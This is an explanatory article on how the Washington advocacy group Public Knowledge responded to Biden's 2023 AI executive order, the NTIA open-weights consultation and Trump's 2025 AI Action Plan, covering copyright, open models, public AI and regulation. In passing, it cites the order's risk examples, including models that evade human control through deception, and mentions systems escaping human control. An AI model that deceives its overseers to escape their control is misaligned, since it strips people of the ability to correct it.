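# Public Knowledge's responses to US executive orders and action plans on AI

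## Public Knowledge and its AI agenda before the first order

Public Knowledge is a nonprofit advocacy organization in Washington, D.C., that works on technology policy. Since 2023 it has responded to the main presidential documents on artificial intelligence: President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, President Donald Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and the orders he signed with it, and Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws. The group had already sent the White House a ten-page version of its AI agenda in July 2023, before Biden signed his order. Readers can compare its later praise and criticism with that version.

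### The organization and its money

Public Knowledge was founded in 2001. Its *Mission Statement* lists its aims as free expression, an open internet, and affordable communications tools and creative works. In it, the group also promises to oppose policies that would limit fair use, the rule in US copyright law that permits some uses of protected works without permission. That promise bears directly on AI because developers train models on copyrighted text, images and music.

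Public Knowledge is a small organization. Its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 reported revenue of about $4.0 million, spending of $3.2 million and 23 employees. Copyright accounted for 53 percent of program spending and broadband for 37 percent. The return did not list AI separately, though some of the copyright work may well have been about AI.

Public Knowledge says that charitable foundations supply most of its revenue and that it caps gifts from any one corporation at 10 percent of its annual budget (roughly $320,000 to $400,000 on the 2023 figures). The Ford Foundation and the Democracy Fund were among its largest donors in 2024, giving at least $300,000 each. In April 2025 the Ford Foundation approved a further $900,000, to run until March 2027. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft also gave at least $100,000 each in 2024, a combined total of at least $400,000,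 or about a tenth of Public Knowledge's 2023 revenue. The cap applies to each company separately, so it does not limit the industry's combined gifts.

Companies with a direct stake in AI rules provide part of Public Knowledge's funding. The group's view of copyright suits these companies, but its view of competition works against them because it wants limits on how the largest technology companies use their data and computing power. Its donors also include Netflix, Disney and the Writers Guild of America West, whose interests in the copyright dispute can differ from those of AI developers.

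### Orders, plans and requests for information

An executive order is a president's binding instruction to federal agencies. It has legal force only if it rests on a power that the Constitution or Congress has given the president (Richards, 2021, *Executive Orders*, Congressional Research Service). An order can therefore tell agencies how to use the powers they have, but it cannot give them powers that Congress has withheld. Courts can review it, and a later president can revoke it. An action plan is weaker. Trump's 2025 plan is not formally binding and recommends steps for agencies to consider (Rubin, Damle and colleagues, 2025, *President Trump's AI Action Plan*). In a request for information, an agency asks the public for written comments before it acts. Responding is voluntary and open to anyone. The agency may promise to consider the comments, but the request does not oblige it to adopt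 any of them.

In May 2023, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president, issued *Request for Information; National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) to prepare a national AI strategy. The request contained 29 questions and limited each reply to ten pages. Public Knowledge filed its reply, *Comments of Public Knowledge* (Garcia, McPherson and colleagues, 2023), on the last day, 7 July. The page limit made it terse. Nicholas Garcia, the group's policy counsel, had filed longer comments, also titled *Comments of Public Knowledge* (Garcia, 2023), with a Commerce Department agency in June, and those often supply the reasoning that the July text leaves out.

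### Two layers of regulators

Public Knowledge held that much of the law AI needs already exists. An agency that polices lending, housing or hiring still does so when a lender, landlord or employer uses software to make decisions. Garcia and colleagues noted that agencies were already acting without a new AI statute. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had affirmed that creditors must explain adverse decisions, the housing department had given guidance on how tenant-screening systems may violate the Fair Housing Act, and other agencies were updating their discrimination guidance to cover automated screening. The group thought agencies might lack staff, especially technologists, and in some areas the legal authority to close a gap.

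It also wanted these agencies to judge for themselves which uses of AI are risky. The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a White House statement of principles, had used a general category of "sensitive domains". Garcia and colleagues objected that a general standard would overburden regulators in some areas and miss dangers in others. As an example, they cited communications networks, which the Blueprint's initial list left out while the Federal Communications Commission was holding public forums on AI.

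Above these agencies the group wanted an expert AI regulator, which Congress would either create or build by greatly widening an existing agency's jurisdiction. The idea goes back to a white paper of October 2018, *The Inevitability of AI Law & Policy*, by Ryan Clough, then the group's general counsel. When Public Knowledge announced the paper, it listed five functions for a new federal authority, and Axios' *How an AI agency could help government wrangle autonomous machines* (2018) filled in what each would involve:

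1. Support the agencies that regulate single sectors on problems they share, such as bias, transparency and privacy, so that they do not duplicate each other's work.
2. Protect public values when the government itself buys and uses AI, and keep it from getting locked in with a vendor.
3. Attract AI practitioners to the civil service and build lasting expertise in one place, for the whole government to consult.
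4. Identify major gaps in the law, for instance over liability and discrimination.
5. Coordinate US strategy on international AI governance.

None of the five functions in the 2018 paper is a power over private companies. Axios noted at the time that the paper proposed neither an overarching regulator nor sweeping rulemaking authority. By 2023, Public Knowledge wanted both rulemaking and enforcement powers. Garcia acknowledged the change in June, writing that the 2018 paper had focused only on the five functions and that the need for stronger powers had since become apparent. The group's July comments also mention the change, more briefly.

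One argument for the stronger version was that industry would welcome it, and both filings cite support from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had written that a new government agency would best implement new rules for highly capable models. But in the passage they cite from Google, the company asks for "sound government policies" and does not mention an agency.

The better argument is that a statute defining AI narrowly may soon fit the technology badly, while an expert agency can revise its rules or decline to apply one that would drive out a new competitor. Garcia saw the Federal Communications Commission as a warning because disputes over how to classify a technology have sometimes delayed its work.

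Axios objected in 2018 that critics of government expansion would dislike a new agency and that politicians might distort its agenda. Public Knowledge replied that the agency would save money by ending duplicated effort. That partly answers the first objection but doesn't address the risk of political interference, which matters more once the agency can write and enforce rules.

Axios reported that the 2018 authority would need legislation, although an executive order could achieve some aspects of it. Without Congress, a president can at least start work on shared expertise, hiring and standards for government purchasing. Only Congress can create a new power to regulate AI developers, so an executive order is not deficient merely because it lacks one.

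The June filing also touched on whether AI requirements should be the same nationwide, a question that became central in 2025. Garcia answered cautiously that uniform rules would give developers confidence and that, to the extent that uniformity was desirable, a single expert regulator was the simplest way to get it. Neither filing asked for federal law to preempt, or displace, state AI laws.

### What the group wanted the rules to do

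The July comments say oversight "cannot be voluntary" and reject industry standards, company policies and voluntary certification as substitutes for it. In June, Garcia did not dismiss audits and certificates, but he worried that without enforceable rules they would become "trust seals", and that companies would write the tests to suit themselves. He therefore wanted the government to help design the assessments, and regulators to be able to examine models even where trade secrets protect them.

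Garcia also wanted clearer liability, which the July comments mostly pass over. He argued that the party that causes a harm should generally be liable for it: a data provider for inaccurate data, a developer for a flaw in the model's design, a deployer for using the model in an unsuitable setting, and a user for illegal use. He conceded that an injured person may be able to see the harm but not tell which of the four caused it.

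Garcia and colleagues argued that technical fixes for bias cannot be enough, because models learn from data that carry the prejudices of the people who made them. They asked for enforceable accountability at every stage, from data collection to deployment, and for developers to involve the communities most likely to be harmed. They also wanted a comprehensive federal privacy law with limits on data brokers and on how much personal data companies may collect. The June filing gives a reason specific to AI: people cannot know whether a model's training data includes information about them, and if that information is wrong, there may be no way to remove it short of deleting the model.

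A few companies control much of the computing power and data needed to build an AI model, and Public Knowledge feared that they would use this control to pick the winners in AI. A cloud company might, for example, refuse to sell computing power to a potential rival at any price unless the rival also handed over an equity stake. In its comments, the group pointed to the American Innovation and Choice Online Act as a remedy. The bill would have barred dominant platforms from discriminating against businesses that depend on them. Public Knowledge separately wanted a regulator for digital platforms, and Garcia thought Congress might sensibly combine it with the AI regulator.

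The second part of the competition argument concerned open-source AI. Pre-training, the first stage of building a model, takes enormous computing power, while adapting a pre-trained model to a particular job takes much less. If someone publishes a pre-trained model, a small company can adapt it and may never need a special relationship with a cloud provider. This argument requires only an open-weight model, one whose learned parameters anyone can download, whether or not its code and training data are public. The comments asked the government to protect open-source AI from attempts to enclose AI research. They did not discuss whether publishing a powerful model could also help people misuse it.

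### A public option for AI

The most ambitious proposal was a "public option" for foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that others adapt to particular tasks. A "democratically accountable entity" would fund, provide and govern a model for the public's benefit, and the model would be open to the public. The group later made this part of what it calls Public AI, which also includes public computing power and data.

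If Congress paid a public body to build a language model, that body would secure computing power, assemble training data from a shared public collection, train the model and open it to everyone. A county government could use the model to build an assistant for benefit applicants, and a startup could use it to build a product. Neither would depend on a private developer's prices or its undisclosed choices about which political topics a chatbot avoids. A body answerable to the public would make those choices instead. Private companies could still sell their own models in competition with the public one.

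A public option goes further than the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which a federal task force had laid out in January 2023 and which Public Knowledge also supported. The NAIRR would give researchers and students computing power, data and training, while a public option would give the general public a working model. The same publicly funded computers and datasets could serve both. The task force had suggested that the National Science Foundation house the NAIRR. Garcia argued in June that the AI regulator should house it instead, so that an agency with enforcement powers could hold the projects it supported to public standards.

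The July comments asked the government only to "consider" a public option. They gave no cost estimate and named no agency to run it. Garcia and colleagues quoted an argument by the security researcher Bruce Schneier and two co-authors that private developers make politically important choices with little democratic oversight. But someone would have to make the same choices for a public model, and the comments proposed no safeguard against an administration that wanted the model to favor its own views.

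### Copyright and creative work

Garcia and colleagues largely sided with developers on training data, writing that most uses of copyrighted work to train generative AI "likely fall under the fair use umbrella". They added that fair use depends heavily on the facts of each case, so the answer might change with the model and how its developer trained it.

The comments also called for tools that let creators keep their works out of training data. This is in slight tension with the first point, because a developer does not need the creator's permission where training is fair use. The comments did not say whether the law should force developers to respect an opt-out. They did say that any opt-out system should not obstruct web archives, search indexes or other fair uses of material gathered from the web, and should not expose private information through metadata.

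The group was less accommodating about AI output. It accepted the Copyright Office's position that copyright does not cover the AI-generated elements of a work, and it suggested that the office could withhold registration from AI-assisted works in fields where policymakers want to discourage the technology. It opposed any copyright in artistic style. It favored a federal right of publicity to address imitations of a person's likeness, because existing protections were a patchwork of state laws. It thought copyright alone was the wrong tool for protecting creative jobs and looked instead to unions, citing the Hollywood writers then on strike for limits on studios' use of AI.

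### Extinction risk and present harms

The request for information had asked about safety and national security, and the July comments open with the possibility that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Garcia and colleagues cited the 2023 statement on extinction risk, signed by hundreds of AI scientists and public figures, and agreed that the danger should be reduced. But they classed it as a low-probability, high-impact event and feared that its extreme stakes would draw attention away from harms that were already happening, such as discrimination and the loss of privacy. They argued that the government should work on both at once, and that work on present harms would also teach it how the technology behaves.

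The comments give no evidence that these risks are "low-probability", and a reader who thinks they are more likely will set different priorities. The claim that present-day work helps with later dangers is plausible for some of that work. Technologists inside agencies, and regulators with access to models, would be useful against both kinds of harm. It is harder to see how enforcing fair-lending law prepares anyone for a system that escapes human control. The group also did not propose any measure aimed specifically at catastrophic risk, such as mandatory safety tests for the most powerful models before release. It discussed disinformation in response to the request's question on national security risks.

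## Biden's order, its implementation and its repeal, 2023 to January 2025

On 30 October 2023, almost four months after Public Knowledge sent the White House its agenda, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which the Federal Register published as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Its 36 pages of instructions for agencies included several that overlapped with the group's requests.

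Biden told agencies to apply existing law to AI. The housing department had to issue more guidance on tenant-screening systems that may violate the Fair Housing Act, and the Labor Department had to publish guidance on discrimination by federal contractors that use AI in hiring. The order only "encouraged" the Federal Trade Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to act, because its definition of an agency excluded independent regulators.

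Biden told the White House budget office to write minimum safeguards for government AI systems that affect people's rights or safety, including checks for discrimination and human review of adverse decisions. He also told the National Science Foundation to launch a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) within 90 days. The order did less on privacy and copyright. The budget office had to take steps to identify the personal data that agencies buy, including from data brokers, and the head of the patent office had to recommend possible executive action on copyright after the Copyright Office published a study of AI.

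### The October 2023 statement

Public Knowledge welcomed the order the same day for addressing privacy, competition and responsible development. Chris Lewis, the group's president, called it "an important first step" but said its impact was limited because agencies could only "lead by example through procurement and research". He asked Congress for a comprehensive privacy law, stronger antitrust protections, and an expert regulator with the resources and authority to keep up with the technology.

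Lewis's description of the order was too narrow. Biden also relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president certain powers over private industry for national defense. Under that act, he told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, the most capable models. The reports had to cover:

- training plans and the security measures around them;
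- who owns and holds the model's weights (its learned parameters), and how the company protects them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous or unwanted behavior.

Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the reporting requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report. Under another statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, Biden told the department to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large models that could be used in cyberattacks.

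None of this is procurement or research. Lewis's main point is still right, though, because these were mostly disclosure requirements. A company had to report its red-team results, but the order set no standard that a model had to meet before release. Lewis's summary also understated the instructions on housing and hiring, which are close to the group's view that existing regulators should apply existing law to AI.

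### Standards and copyright at NIST

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards and guidance, was responsible for much of the follow-up work. In February 2024, Garcia responded to NIST's request for information about the guidelines it had to produce. He supported the work and called industry standards a "stepping stone", but repeated the group's view that voluntary standards would eventually need the backing of enforceable law, ideally under an expert regulator. He also warned NIST not to let the largest companies dominate the process and write standards that shut out smaller competitors.

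Garcia's most specific proposal was to let developers meet any transparency requirement by publishing their whole training dataset. Writing reports and summaries about a dataset takes staff, which small companies and open-source projects may not have. Publishing the data instead would save paperwork and let outsiders check it themselves. But a dataset gathered from the web may contain personal information and copyrighted works, and publishing it would spread both further. The February comments do not discuss this risk, although Garcia had raised the problem of personal information in training data only eight months earlier.

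Garcia doubted that technical tools for detecting AI-generated content would stay ahead of people determined to spread disinformation. He put more emphasis on journalism, public education, content moderation and oversight of platforms.

NIST then drafted a "profile" of generative AI, a voluntary guide to the technology's risks and how to manage them. Garcia praised the draft in June 2024 but thought it handled copyright badly. He argued that legal penalties already give developers a strong reason to avoid infringement, while many other harms, such as biased output, have few consequences for them. If NIST stressed copyright as well, cautious developers would drop useful training data, and a model trained on narrower data might be more biased.

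He asked NIST to replace the draft's advice to use licensed or open-source data with advice to use "trusted sources" and get an independent legal review. He also wanted NIST to say explicitly that a fair use analysis is an acceptable way to manage copyright risk, and to remove language that readers could take as support for paying news publishers.

The point about incentives is good, but Garcia went too far in describing infringement risks as purely economic and contrasting them with harms to people and society. An illustrator who loses most of her income suffers a serious economic harm. Garcia was also too confident that copyright risk is predictable. A developer can use statutory damages to estimate what losing a case would cost, but not how likely it is to lose, and litigation over AI training was still under way.

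The June comments also covered provenance tracking, which attaches a record of a file's origin and edits to the file. Garcia warned that this record could identify users, especially if it is hidden or hard to remove, and that copyright owners might use inaccurate records to support false claims. He asked NIST to tell developers to weigh these risks before adopting the technique.

### The dispute over open weights

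The order also required the Commerce Department to consult the public on powerful models whose weights are widely available. It said these models can help innovation but that users can remove their safeguards. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that had received Garcia's long filing in June 2023, ran the consultation. Public Knowledge signed a joint letter on 25 March 2024 and filed its own comments two days later.

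The consultation concerned "dual-use foundation models", which the order defines as models that are trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters and work in many contexts. They must also perform very well, or be easily modified to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples are helping non-experts to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model with added safeguards still meets the definition.

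Garcia and two colleagues, John Bergmayer and Elise Phillips, doubted that foundation models would remain a sensible target for regulation. Smaller models were starting to rival the largest ones, and more people wanted to run them on their own hardware, so rules designed for a few giant cloud models might soon miss much of what mattered.

They also thought "dual-use" was the wrong description. In their view, a model is truly dual-use if its intended purpose necessarily creates the danger. For instance, a system built to patch software flaws needs nearly the same abilities as one built to exploit them, and its developer can plan for that. A large language model, by contrast, is a general-purpose tool that people can misuse because it handles all kinds of language well. They worried that strict rules for such tools would restrict privacy, speech and innovation.

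I would not dismiss the distinction, but it does less work than they wanted.

Public Knowledge's comments describe "dual-use" as having both benign and dangerous uses, a definition that would include email. The order's definition is much narrower because it requires strong performance at seriously dangerous tasks. A model that can help a novice build a weapon is just as dangerous if its developer meant it to be a general assistant.

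#### What evidence the group demanded

Twenty-three organizations and 24 academics signed the joint letter *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024). They wanted policy based on clear evidence of "marginal risk", meaning the risk that an open model adds to what people can already do with closed models and older technology. To show that open models make disinformation worse, for example, a regulator would have to compare them with closed image generators and Photoshop. The signers conceded that openness may sometimes increase risk. They opposed broad export controls on model weights and wanted measures of risk that did not depend solely on the computing power used in training.

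Garcia and his colleagues adopted the same test. The test is reasonable because a restriction does little good if the same harm is just as easy without the restricted model. But the only risk they worked through was disinformation, which is a favorable case for them. The comparison is harder for weapons or cyberattacks, because the developer of a closed model can monitor its users and cut off access, while nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The comments also use "marginal" in two senses. The word first means additional risk, but the comments later state that open models "generally present only marginal risks", as if it meant small.

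They said more about the benefits of open models. Outsiders can examine an open model for bias, and a new company can build on it without paying for pre-training. They cited as a precedent the 1956 antitrust settlement that made the Bell System license its existing patents royalty-free. The settlement opened up 7,820 patents, and young companies built on them. The comparison is limited because a court-backed settlement bound Bell, whereas an AI company that publishes one model can keep the next one closed.

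#### Testing and liability

In their comments, Garcia and his colleagues asked for clear rules that burden small developers less and that regulators can revise. They also proposed a substantial change to liability, which would hold AI developers to a higher standard than other software companies. Software companies usually use their license terms to disclaim responsibility for defects, which makers of power tools or toys generally cannot do.

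Under their proposal, the developer of an open model could submit it for testing and certification before release. If the model passed, the developer would face only the lenient liability that applies to ordinary software. A developer who skipped certification would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable harms, so an injured person would not have to prove carelessness.

This goes well beyond the order's reporting duties, and beyond the July 2023 agenda, which had no proposal for testing models before release. It could also hurt the people the group most wanted to protect. A large company can pay for certification or a lawsuit, but a volunteer who publishes a model may not be able to afford either. The comments do not name a body to run the tests or estimate their cost.

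#### The July 2024 report

NTIA received 332 comments and published its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* in July 2024. The agency found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act, possibly by restricting access to models. It also admitted that waiting had a weakness, because evidence of a serious danger might appear only after someone had released a model that posed it.

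The agency used NTIA's version of the marginal-risk test, which closely matches the one in the joint letter. Many others had also commented, so the similarity doesn't show that Public Knowledge changed the outcome.

Public Knowledge called the report "an important policy landmark". Garcia said it had correctly found that concrete evidence did not support many of the arguments for restrictions. The group's announcement said there was insufficient evidence to justify restrictions, but omitted the report's finding that the evidence could not rule out future restrictions either. Garcia did welcome the plan to monitor models and respond to new risks. The agency's own fact sheet had a similar slant, presenting the recommendations as support for making powerful models widely available (NTIA, 2024).

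### What Congress was still missing

Lewis's three requests to Congress had made limited progress by then. In May 2024 a bipartisan group of senators published a roadmap for AI legislation, following a series of forums. Lewis had spoken about privacy at one of them. Public Knowledge was glad that the senators supported a comprehensive privacy law and took discrimination, job losses and deepfakes seriously.

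Lewis found the roadmap lacking on the other two requests. He supported its backing for the NAIRR but said this would not stop companies with the most data and computing power from becoming lasting monopolies. He wanted rules against self-preferencing, where a platform favors its own products, and a study of further public investment, including Public AI systems. The roadmap also had no plan for lasting oversight, and Lewis again proposed an expert regulator, this time for both AI and digital platforms. He also objected that the senators had not mentioned fair use, a complaint he had not made in October.

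### The repeal

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which by the White House's count rescinded 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda on many subjects. Three days later he signed *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. They also had to review agencies' actions under Biden's order and identify any that obstructed the new policy, so that agencies could suspend, revise or rescind them. The budget office had 60 days to revise its two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI.

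The revocation had a limited immediate effect because much of the work the order required was already done. The law firm Wiley Rein noted in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025) that agencies had reported meeting nearly all of their deadlines by the end of 2024. Reports like NTIA's were finished. Continuing duties were more vulnerable, and developers' reporting to the Commerce Department no longer had a presidential instruction behind it.

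The White House defended the repeal in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), which said that Biden's order had imposed "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" and government control on AI companies, and that American AI must be free from "ideological bias". Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, told the Washington Examiner (*Trump reestablishes AI Wild West with executive order*, 2025) that Biden had tried to "tightly monitor and control" the design of new models. The Washington Times (2025) quoted another supporter of repeal, Bob Gourley, a former Defense Intelligence Agency technology chief, who argued that most of AI's problems require faster innovation. Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group, called Biden's order government overreach and said that repeal would preserve "the proper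 limits of presidential emergency powers".

The last argument has the most support in the text. Biden had used a defense production law to demand information about commercial products and an emergency law to reach cloud companies. Trump acted under the emergency-powers laws when he notified Congress of the repeal in March, in *House Document 119-28* (2025). People who agreed with Biden's aims could still think Congress should grant such powers in a new law.

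The claim about burdens is weaker. The 10²⁶ threshold exempted all but the largest training runs, and the White House fact sheet gave no estimate of compliance costs. "Control" of design also overstates a duty to report. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025), a privacy group that condemned the repeal, said there was no evidence that basic transparency and reporting had held AI back.

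Public Knowledge appears to have made no statement about the repeal of Biden's order in January 2025. It described the order six months later in *Hopes and Fears for President Trump's AI Action Plan*, a blog post published the day before Trump's plan. According to the post, the order "simply required federal agencies" to ensure that AI adopted by the government respected civil rights law and did not promote discrimination in areas such as housing and healthcare.

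The post's account is fair for the part of the order most relevant to complaints about "woke" AI, which the post was answering, but it is wrong as a description of the whole order. It leaves out the reporting duties, the cloud rules, the work at NIST and the open-weights consultation, in which Public Knowledge itself had taken part. It is too narrow even on discrimination, because the guidance on tenant screening concerned private landlords as well as the government. It also doesn't explain why Americans for Prosperity was complaining about emergency powers.

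## The AI Action Plan of July 2025

In February 2025 the White House asked the public what to put in the AI action plan that Trump had ordered, and it received more than 10,000 responses. Garcia (2025) responded for Public Knowledge on 15 March in *Request for Information on the Development of an AI Action Plan*. He said the administration's goals of "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security" matched the group's mission, and he proposed four priorities.

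### The four priorities

Garcia first asked the administration to protect "the rights to read and learn", the group's phrase for the freedom to analyze published works, which it says includes training AI on them. He argued that developers building a dataset copy works for a different purpose than their authors intended, and that the copies do not replace the originals in the market. Training then turns the dataset into a model, a new product with general uses. Garcia saw a competing book written with the model as the same competition that authors face from anyone who has read and learned from their work. Imitating a style is also lawful, because copyright protects particular expression, not ideas, styles or methods.

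He also argued that if developers had to buy licenses for training data, small companies and nonprofits could not afford to compete. Media companies, he said, would have a reason to merge, because a larger catalog would give them more bargaining power, and creative workers would then have fewer buyers for their work.

The case for open-source development mostly repeated the group's earlier comments on open weights. Garcia stressed that openness comes in degrees, so a company that publishes only its model's weights, or information about its training data, still helps others. He suggested tax breaks, grants and public recognition for companies that open up their systems.

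The longest part of the comments covered Public AI, meaning public computing power, data and models. Garcia compared it to rural electrification and the interstate highways, which helped businesses of every size without the government choosing among them. He used the internet as a cautionary example because the government paid for much of the early research but private companies took over the physical network, which he blamed for slow and expensive broadband.

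Garcia wanted the government to build its own computing centers instead of subsidizing private ones. They could be in national laboratories and universities, with smaller local programs in schools and libraries. He backed the CREATE AI Act, a bill to make the NAIRR permanent, but wanted pilots that also served small businesses and individuals. The Library of Congress could prepare public datasets. Federal laboratories and universities could build models for the government, which would then depend less on outside vendors and could release the models to everyone. These proposals were much more concrete than the "public option" of 2023, although Garcia still did not estimate their cost.

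The last priority was standards for transparency and explainability. Garcia argued that people will not trust AI in hiring, lending or healthcare unless they can get an understandable explanation of a decision. He wanted NIST and the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested advanced models, to coordinate "voluntary, consensus-driven" standards, backed by audits and independent testing.

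### What changed after 2023

The March comments omitted the expert AI regulator that had been central to the group's agenda since 2023. Garcia, who had rejected voluntary oversight with three colleagues in July 2023, now described voluntary standards as the framework that would ensure transparency. He still wanted audits and certifications to be "meaningful, enforceable", but did not say who would enforce them. The comments also no longer mentioned a federal privacy law, a larger role for unions, or the risk of human extinction.

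Public Knowledge's position on copyright and AI training became firmer after 2023. That year, the group thought that most training was "likely" fair use, but that this depended on the facts. In March 2025, Garcia used the heading "AI Training is Noninfringing" and no longer asked for tools that would let creators keep their works out of training data.

Public Knowledge gave no reason for these changes in the comments or on the web page that introduces them, *2025 Artificial Intelligence Action Plan Comments* (2025). The closest it came was in its blog post of 22 July, where it said it had chosen its hopes for the plan partly because they "fit with the administration's innovation-focused agenda". The same thinking probably shaped the March comments, but this is an inference. The group also wrote in the July post that voluntary standards "cannot be the endpoint", so it had probably left enforcement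 out to suit its audience and not because it had changed its mind.

The firmer line on copyright is harder to explain. No court had yet ruled for a developer on training a large language model. In February 2025, a month before Garcia filed, Judge Stephanos Bibas had rejected a fair use defense from Ross Intelligence, a startup that had trained a legal search tool on a competitor's material. Garcia did not mention the case, but he complained at length about media companies lobbying for broader copyright. That may account for the change in tone, though this is a guess.

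### The hopes and fears of 22 July

The day before the plan came out, Public Knowledge said it still hoped for public funding for AI research and scientific institutions, and for a preference for open-source models in government purchasing. Google and the Federation of American Scientists had also requested the funding. Meta, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had supported the open-source preference, and Meta, which publishes open-weight models, stood to gain from it.

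Public Knowledge feared that the administration would let companies escape existing law, for example through "regulatory sandboxes", where companies can test products under relaxed rules. It also expected the public to benefit too little from the infrastructure plans, with public resources going to private data centers and fossil fuels. It wanted wind, solar, geothermal and nuclear power instead of fossil fuels.

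Public Knowledge's longest argument concerned a reported order against "woke" AI. The group wrote that no AI system can be neutral or free of values, because designing one always involves choices and trade-offs, so repealing rules on equity replaces one set of values with another. It thought a democratic government should openly choose pluralism and equality. To show what "neutrality" might mean in practice, it cited an amendment by Senator Ted Cruz to an AI bill in the previous Congress. The amendment, which never became law, would have prohibited policies requiring AI to be designed to prevent disparate impacts, where a system disadvantages one group, even unintentionally.

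The premise is right, since someone has to decide what a model learns from and which requests it refuses. But some models are more even-handed than others, and a government can reasonably want a more even-handed one. Public Knowledge also wrote that in a democracy the government "must" have a viewpoint. Trump's administration was an elected government with a viewpoint, so the group couldn't use this principle to show that the administration's view was wrong. It had to rely on its separate argument that the administration's policies were discriminatory.

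In case the federal plan turned out badly, Public Knowledge joined more than 90 technology, labor, consumer, environmental justice and other groups in launching the People's AI Action Plan. The coalition presented it as an alternative that would put the public's interests ahead of the industry's.

### The plan and the three orders

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on 23 July. Three of Trump's advisers, Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, signed its introduction. They argued that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military advantages, so the United States must innovate and build faster than its rivals. They quoted Vice President JD Vance's claim that onerous regulation would "unfairly benefit incumbents". They promised that AI would complement American workers' labor instead of replacing it, and wanted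 AI systems to pursue "objective truth" instead of "social engineering agendas".

Trump signed three orders the same day. According to TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government*, they did the following:

- *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* told agencies to use only "neutral, nonpartisan" models.
- *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* opened federal land to data centers and the power plants that supply them.
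- *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* set up a program to sell complete packages of American AI technology abroad.

Public Knowledge responded that evening with *President Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark*, in which Garcia called the plan "action without vision or direction" and a "handout" to powerful technology companies. The statement did not discuss the export order.

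#### Regulation

Public Knowledge said that the plan "removes state and federal regulatory requirements", but the plan only made recommendations and could not remove any requirements itself. It advised agencies to revise or repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI, and to consider a state's AI laws when awarding AI funding. It also said the federal government should not interfere with "prudent" state laws. The most immediate threat to existing protections was a review of the Federal Trade Commission's past orders and settlements to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The plan also included the regulatory sandboxes the group had feared, but didn't specify which rules participants could skip.

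The statement's claim that technology companies would get "free rein" is mostly fair for companies that develop models. The administration was stricter in other areas, proposing new export controls on components of chipmaking equipment. It also wanted federally funded research institutions to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers, and it wanted this enforced rather than left to voluntary promises.

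Vance's point about incumbents deserves a fuller answer than the statement gave. Garcia himself had argued in 2024 that small companies may lack the staff for compliance paperwork. But cutting paperwork doesn't reduce large companies' other advantages, such as their data and computing power.

#### Bias and discrimination

The claim that the plan "eliminates protections against bias and discrimination" is too strong. The White House recommended that NIST delete references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary guidance. Civil rights law stayed in force, and the plan encouraged regulators to explore using AI evaluations when applying existing law. Trump had already revoked, in January, Biden's instructions on discrimination.

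The White House's order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* is also narrower than the group's language suggests, since it covers large language models that agencies buy. AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025) summarizes the order's two principles as truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, though national security systems can get exceptions. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reported that the order also says the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private market.

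A ban on intentional bias does not require a value-free system, so the order partly avoids the group's philosophical objection. The political objection is stronger, because Trump introduced the order as a measure against "woke Marxist lunacy", which is not a neutral standard. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* contrasted his approach with Biden's, which had treated unlawful discrimination by AI as a harm to prevent. The order might also lead a company that sells the same model to agencies and the public to change it for both.

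#### Competition and public investment

Public Knowledge said that the plan "fails to address competition concerns". The plan contains no antitrust measures, and Trump made light of the subject in his speech that day. He recalled wanting to break up the chipmaker Nvidia "before I learned the facts of life" (Roll Call, 2025). He dropped the idea after hearing that a rival would need at least ten years to catch up.

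But the plan does address one of Public Knowledge's main worries, that startups and academics cannot get computing power. They often have to sign long contracts with the largest cloud companies. The White House proposed a financial market where they could buy computing power like a commodity, for immediate or later use. This might let them buy it for shorter periods, but it wouldn't necessarily add new sellers.

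Garcia had a stronger case in saying that the plan did too little about data, computing power and research talent. The plan has proposals on all three, including large scientific datasets and recruitment of AI researchers into government, but it gives no budget for them. The administration supported a "lean" NAIRR that would draw on computing power, data and models from private companies. It had no plan for publicly owned computing power that small businesses could use, or for a public model. These were the core of Public AI, and the group had written more pages about them in March than about anything else.

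Garcia also said the plan continued an attack on "the very institutions of science and learning". The plan's text contains no such attack, but the complaint applies to the administration's cuts to research funding, which the group had criticized in its blog post the day before.

#### Climate and energy

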